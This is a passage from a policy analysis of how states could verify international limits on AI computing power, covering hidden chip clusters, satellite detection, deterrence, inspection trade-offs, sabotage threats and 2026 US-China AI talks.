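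Chip accounting would have to improve a lot before these shares were realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million H100-equivalents to remain untraced, about 5 percent of the stock they counted. If the stock grew to 200 million and states recorded every new chip, that share would shrink to 0.5 percent. But if states missed 1 percent of the new chips, another 1.8 million would be untraced, more than three times as many as the covert project has.

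The power needed for 500,000 H100-equivalents depends on the chips. That much computing capacity would draw about 400 MW of IT power with the chips at Stargate Abilene, and only about 100 MW with those Epoch AI expects in the fifth building at Google Omaha. A single site of either size would be well above the detection floor, but the newer chips could also be split among ten sites of about 10 MW each, and a search for sites that small is much less reliable.

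At 40 percent of full speed, a project of this size could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. That would breach the training limit in every proposal above that sets one. Plan A's designers are less worried because they compare the project with legal AI development, which would have about 200 times as much computing power. They regard computing power as a key driver of progress, so they expect the covert project to fall far behind.

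That expectation also depends on how much the project can learn from others. Plan A makes AI research public, so a covert project could read it. To reduce this advantage, the designers want legal developers to progress mainly by using more computing power rather than by finding better algorithms. A covert project could copy a published algorithm very easily, but it would still need more chips to copy a larger training run. The plan therefore depends partly on the research restrictions that outside observers are least able to check.

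An agreement that dismantled most chips could tolerate fewer hidden ones. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be minor in a world with 200 million, but might be the most powerful cluster left after most chips were dismantled. However, its owners would struggle to replace old chips if nobody was making new ones. They might also need to build robots, factories or weapons before they could use an advanced model to dominate other states, and observers could notice that. This second constraint would apply less to cyberattacks, which need no new industry.

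The hidden share also affects how strict the checks at monitored sites should be. If 0.1 percent of the world's computing power is hidden, checks that slow illegal training at monitored sites by a factor of 1,000 make those sites, taken together, about as useful to a cheater as the hidden chips. Slowing training there further brings little benefit unless states also find more of the hidden chips.

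Plan A forecasts very high confidence by 2040 that no covert project exists. Time should help, because a secret project has to avoid discovery every year. If the chance of discovery were 10 percent each year, for example, and independent from year to year, observers would have a 69 percent chance of finding the project within eleven years. In reality, a building that satellite analysts wrongly cleared in the first year may look just as harmless in the tenth, while new informants or a change of government could give observers a fresh chance.

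The estimates for covert projects are much less certain than this arithmetic might suggest. *additional research for plan a* describes the modelling as the team's current best guess and says that many members had different intuitions. The team remains substantially uncertain and thinks more work could easily improve the analysis. The estimates help identify which assumptions matter, but they aren't evidence that states could find 99.75 percent of the world's AI chips.

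### Why finding hidden clusters fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks for states: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first of these to become infeasible as the compute threshold falls. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and have fewer employees who might reveal them.

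A lower threshold makes monitoring known chips more expensive but not much harder. Verifiers check each chip individually, so the same checks work for a cluster of 100 or 100,000. If they can't tell what some chips are doing, the operator has to switch those chips off, and the verifiers keep checking that they stay off. Gathering chips in a few monitored facilities makes this easier, because the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

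The narrow supply chain also makes it feasible to track new chips, and in the worst case states could stop production. If the threshold were very low, a state might eventually be able to make simple but useful chips in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than a cluster at the same threshold, so the search for clusters would still fail before the search for factories.

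Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. If developers learned to train dangerous models on the excluded hardware, states would have to monitor far more machines, many without the necessary security features. Verifiers might use external devices instead, but Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether these could cover every case.

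Koopmanschap and Barten also compare the three tasks unevenly. For hidden sites, they consider a state that tries to deceive observers. For the other two, they assume that states have put the controls in place, and don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Yet a powerful state could refuse to close a chip factory or switch off a data center. The analysis is convincing about the technical effect of a lower threshold, but it does not establish which task would fail first for political reasons.

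Existing proposals focus less on finding hidden chips than on monitoring known ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include satellites. They list no method for finding hidden capacity in Aguirre's proposal or in the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, although the latter includes challenge inspections, which could also help with suspected hidden sites. Only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection, because progress may be harder there than on the other tasks.

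### How likely detection has to be

States might be able to tolerate an imperfect search if the risk of getting caught still deterred them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes this argument about cheating at monitored facilities. A state that wants to stay in an agreement has to keep its cheating secret, so even a moderate chance of discovery may be enough to stop it. The argument borrows a model from cryptography by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. In its simplest form, the condition is:

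chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the penalty for getting caught has to be more than five times the gain to deter cheating. A penalty that large may be achievable for a small violation, since a state could lose access to foreign markets and chips. It would be much harder to achieve if cheating gave the state a lasting military lead. The other parties would also have to impose the penalty, and the long argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar shows that they may not agree on how.

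The model fits monitored sites better than hidden ones. At a monitored site, verifiers can raise the chance of detection by checking more samples of the chips' work. With an undeclared cluster, neither the observer nor the cheater knows the chance of discovery, and the cheater may underestimate it or overrate its own concealment. Publishing good results from satellite searches could strengthen deterrence but could also show cheaters which features to avoid.

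### The conflict between reassurance and secrecy

Negotiations on a nuclear test ban show why states may reject checks that are technically possible. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that neither number came from seismology. Inspections could help distinguish a small nuclear test from an earthquake, but they also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest for outsiders to verify.

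Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) treat this conflict as a general reason why arms control is rare. According to Daley's account of their work, a state needs enough information to be sure its rival is complying, but the same information may reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst if outside observation is inadequate and inspectors have to enter facilities used for both permitted and forbidden work. It largely does not arise with missile silos, because they are easy to recognise and have no civilian use.

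Like a missile base, an AI cluster is a large industrial site, but it can serve businesses, scientists and spies at the same time. An inspector checking a training run might want to know how many chips the operator has, how they are connected and when they are in use. Daley points out that these details could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Even aggregate reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

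Daley argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. Better analysis can detect more violations, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data. A state that fears this will provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Politicians who oppose the agreement can then demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. The historical parts of this argument are well supported, but Daley does not measure how strong the feedback would be for AI.

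His proposed remedy is "filterability", which means designing checks to reveal only whether a state is complying. The inspected state should also be able to confirm what the verifier collected and kept. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that this would work for frontier computing against a hostile government.

The feedback affects satellite images only partly, because a state that fears spying may put a substation indoors but cannot refuse to be photographed. An image of a roof also reveals little about the algorithms used inside. However, analysts can learn more by combining it with hiring, power and supply chain data, and better AI would help them do this. Outside observation therefore exposes fewer secrets than an inspection, but it also gives less assurance that a state is complying.

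### Gathering chips and switching them off

Gathering chips at declared sites removes some sources of distrust but creates others. Inspectors could account for the chips in a few dozen buildings without visiting unrelated laboratories and military bases, and the monitored state would know exactly where the inspectors were going. But the state would have to reveal how many chips it had and put them where an enemy could destroy them. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. A state might accept a rival knowing the location of its commercial data centers, which is mostly public already, but object to moving its intelligence agencies' computers to declared sites.

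Verified power-off avoids much of the conflict because idle chips have no current workload to reveal. The operator could erase or remove stored data before inspectors arrived. Inspectors could then seal the power equipment and count the chips, and satellites with thermal sensors could check between visits that a large site stayed cold. These checks could become stricter without exposing more about the owner's models. This is consistent with Daley's argument, because he claims only that an improvement can worsen another problem, and his argument remains strong for clusters that are running.

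Owners lose the use of any chips they switch off. A restarted cluster could break a low limit within days, so seals and cameras that raise an immediate alarm would be much more useful than an occasional thermal image.

Neither measure finds undeclared chips. The better they work at known sites, the more the remaining doubts will concern hidden sites, and the other state may then ask to inspect buildings that have nothing to do with AI. If one of these is a military command centre, its owner will have a good reason to refuse even if it contains no undeclared chips. Daley's feedback would then recur in the part of verification where satellites are least reliable. Chip tracking could reduce the pressure for such inspections by showing that few chips were missing, provided both states trusted the original count.

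### Warning instead of a cap

Daley considers an agreement that would let both sides continue developing AI but require them to declare large training runs in advance and allow monitors to check those runs. He calls such mutual warning a weaker bargain than a cap. Neither side has to stop at an agreed level, but each is less likely to be surprised. He thinks such an agreement is most plausible if neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A leader that did expect this would have little reason to warn its rival.

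A warning agreement may be easier to negotiate than a cap on cluster size, but it is harder to check from outside because it concerns what the chips are doing, which satellite images cannot show. It would therefore need more inspectors or monitoring devices, which are the checks that raise the greatest fear of spying.

Gathering chips at declared sites would help with both agreements. Under a warning agreement, monitors could measure how much computing power the site used and compare it with the declared runs. Powering chips off would be less useful, because this agreement is meant to let development continue. It could still be used on chips whose owner refused monitoring, so that the owner would have to choose between keeping the work secret and continuing it.

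Monitoring could also detect a violation too late to prevent it. Daley says that detecting a run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives information but not warning. He wants continuous checks during training, rapid procedures for settling suspicions, and graduated penalties. Satellites could give earlier warning by revealing new construction, so a practical agreement might require states to declare both new clusters and large runs. Outside observers could check much of what states declare about clusters, leaving the monitors to concentrate on the runs.

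Some critics reject the comparison with arms control altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argues that counting and capping weapons does not suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability. It sees the contest between the United States and China as an industrial competition over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good reason to expect both countries to resist limits, but it has less bearing on whether states could verify a limit on computing power.

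### Deterrence without a treaty

States might also discourage dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Proponents call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. They argue that a rival's project threatens other states whether it succeeds or its developers lose control of the AI. Those states could respond by secretly sabotaging a training run or, in the extreme, by physically attacking data centers.

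Such threats also depend on finding the rival's clusters. A strict treaty would require the observer to count every chip, but here the observer would only need to locate the projects that could give the rival a decisive lead. Satellites are well suited to finding them if they occupy large campuses. But relying on sabotage could make outside observation harder, because a state that expects an attack has a strong reason to hide, bury or divide its clusters, and without a treaty it has made no promise to leave them visible.

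Critics object that a state may know where the clusters are but not when to act. Progress can come from a better algorithm, and a training run that produces a dangerous model may look the same from outside as an ordinary one. If the threatening state acts too early, it may start a war over a harmless project, but by the time it has clear evidence, the rival may already have copied the finished model elsewhere. This is a serious weakness because satellites are much more useful for locating clusters than for judging when to act.

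A treaty would not necessarily remove the threat of force. The MIRI draft provides for disrupting superintelligence projects if other measures fail, and Plan A deliberately leads to what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Under either, knowing where the chips are would help with targeting as well as verification. States might accept this if each side's chips were equally exposed, but a government that fears a first strike would have another reason to keep some chips in reserve.

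### The state of US-China talks

American and Chinese officials have so far discussed warnings and testing, but not verified limits on computing power. The two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a larger meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that Beijing naturally views American proposals for limits as a trap.

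The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries with its ability to break into computer systems. But Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center said in May that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance.

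*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue that came out of the September summit was to meet by November. The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily limited to superhuman systems. The passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both governments' announcements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions verification or a limit on AI development.

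In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same aims for the meeting in Shenzhen and adds that Bessent warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Exchanging testing methods could build some technical trust, but it would not let either side check the other's clusters.

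Bessent said after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Satellites could not verify the agreement even if it were in writing, because they cannot observe who makes a decision. Trump also said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so a binding limit on training clusters looks unlikely for now.

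Researchers have raised verification more directly than the governments have in public. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues discuss three ways to check AI commitments, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They say the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will require work with public authorities and industry.

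In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology and prepare diplomatic options now, although they are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. Joint technical work can begin before a treaty. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the nuclear test ban treaty. He argues that AI needs much shorter cycles of development and testing, which could start with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.
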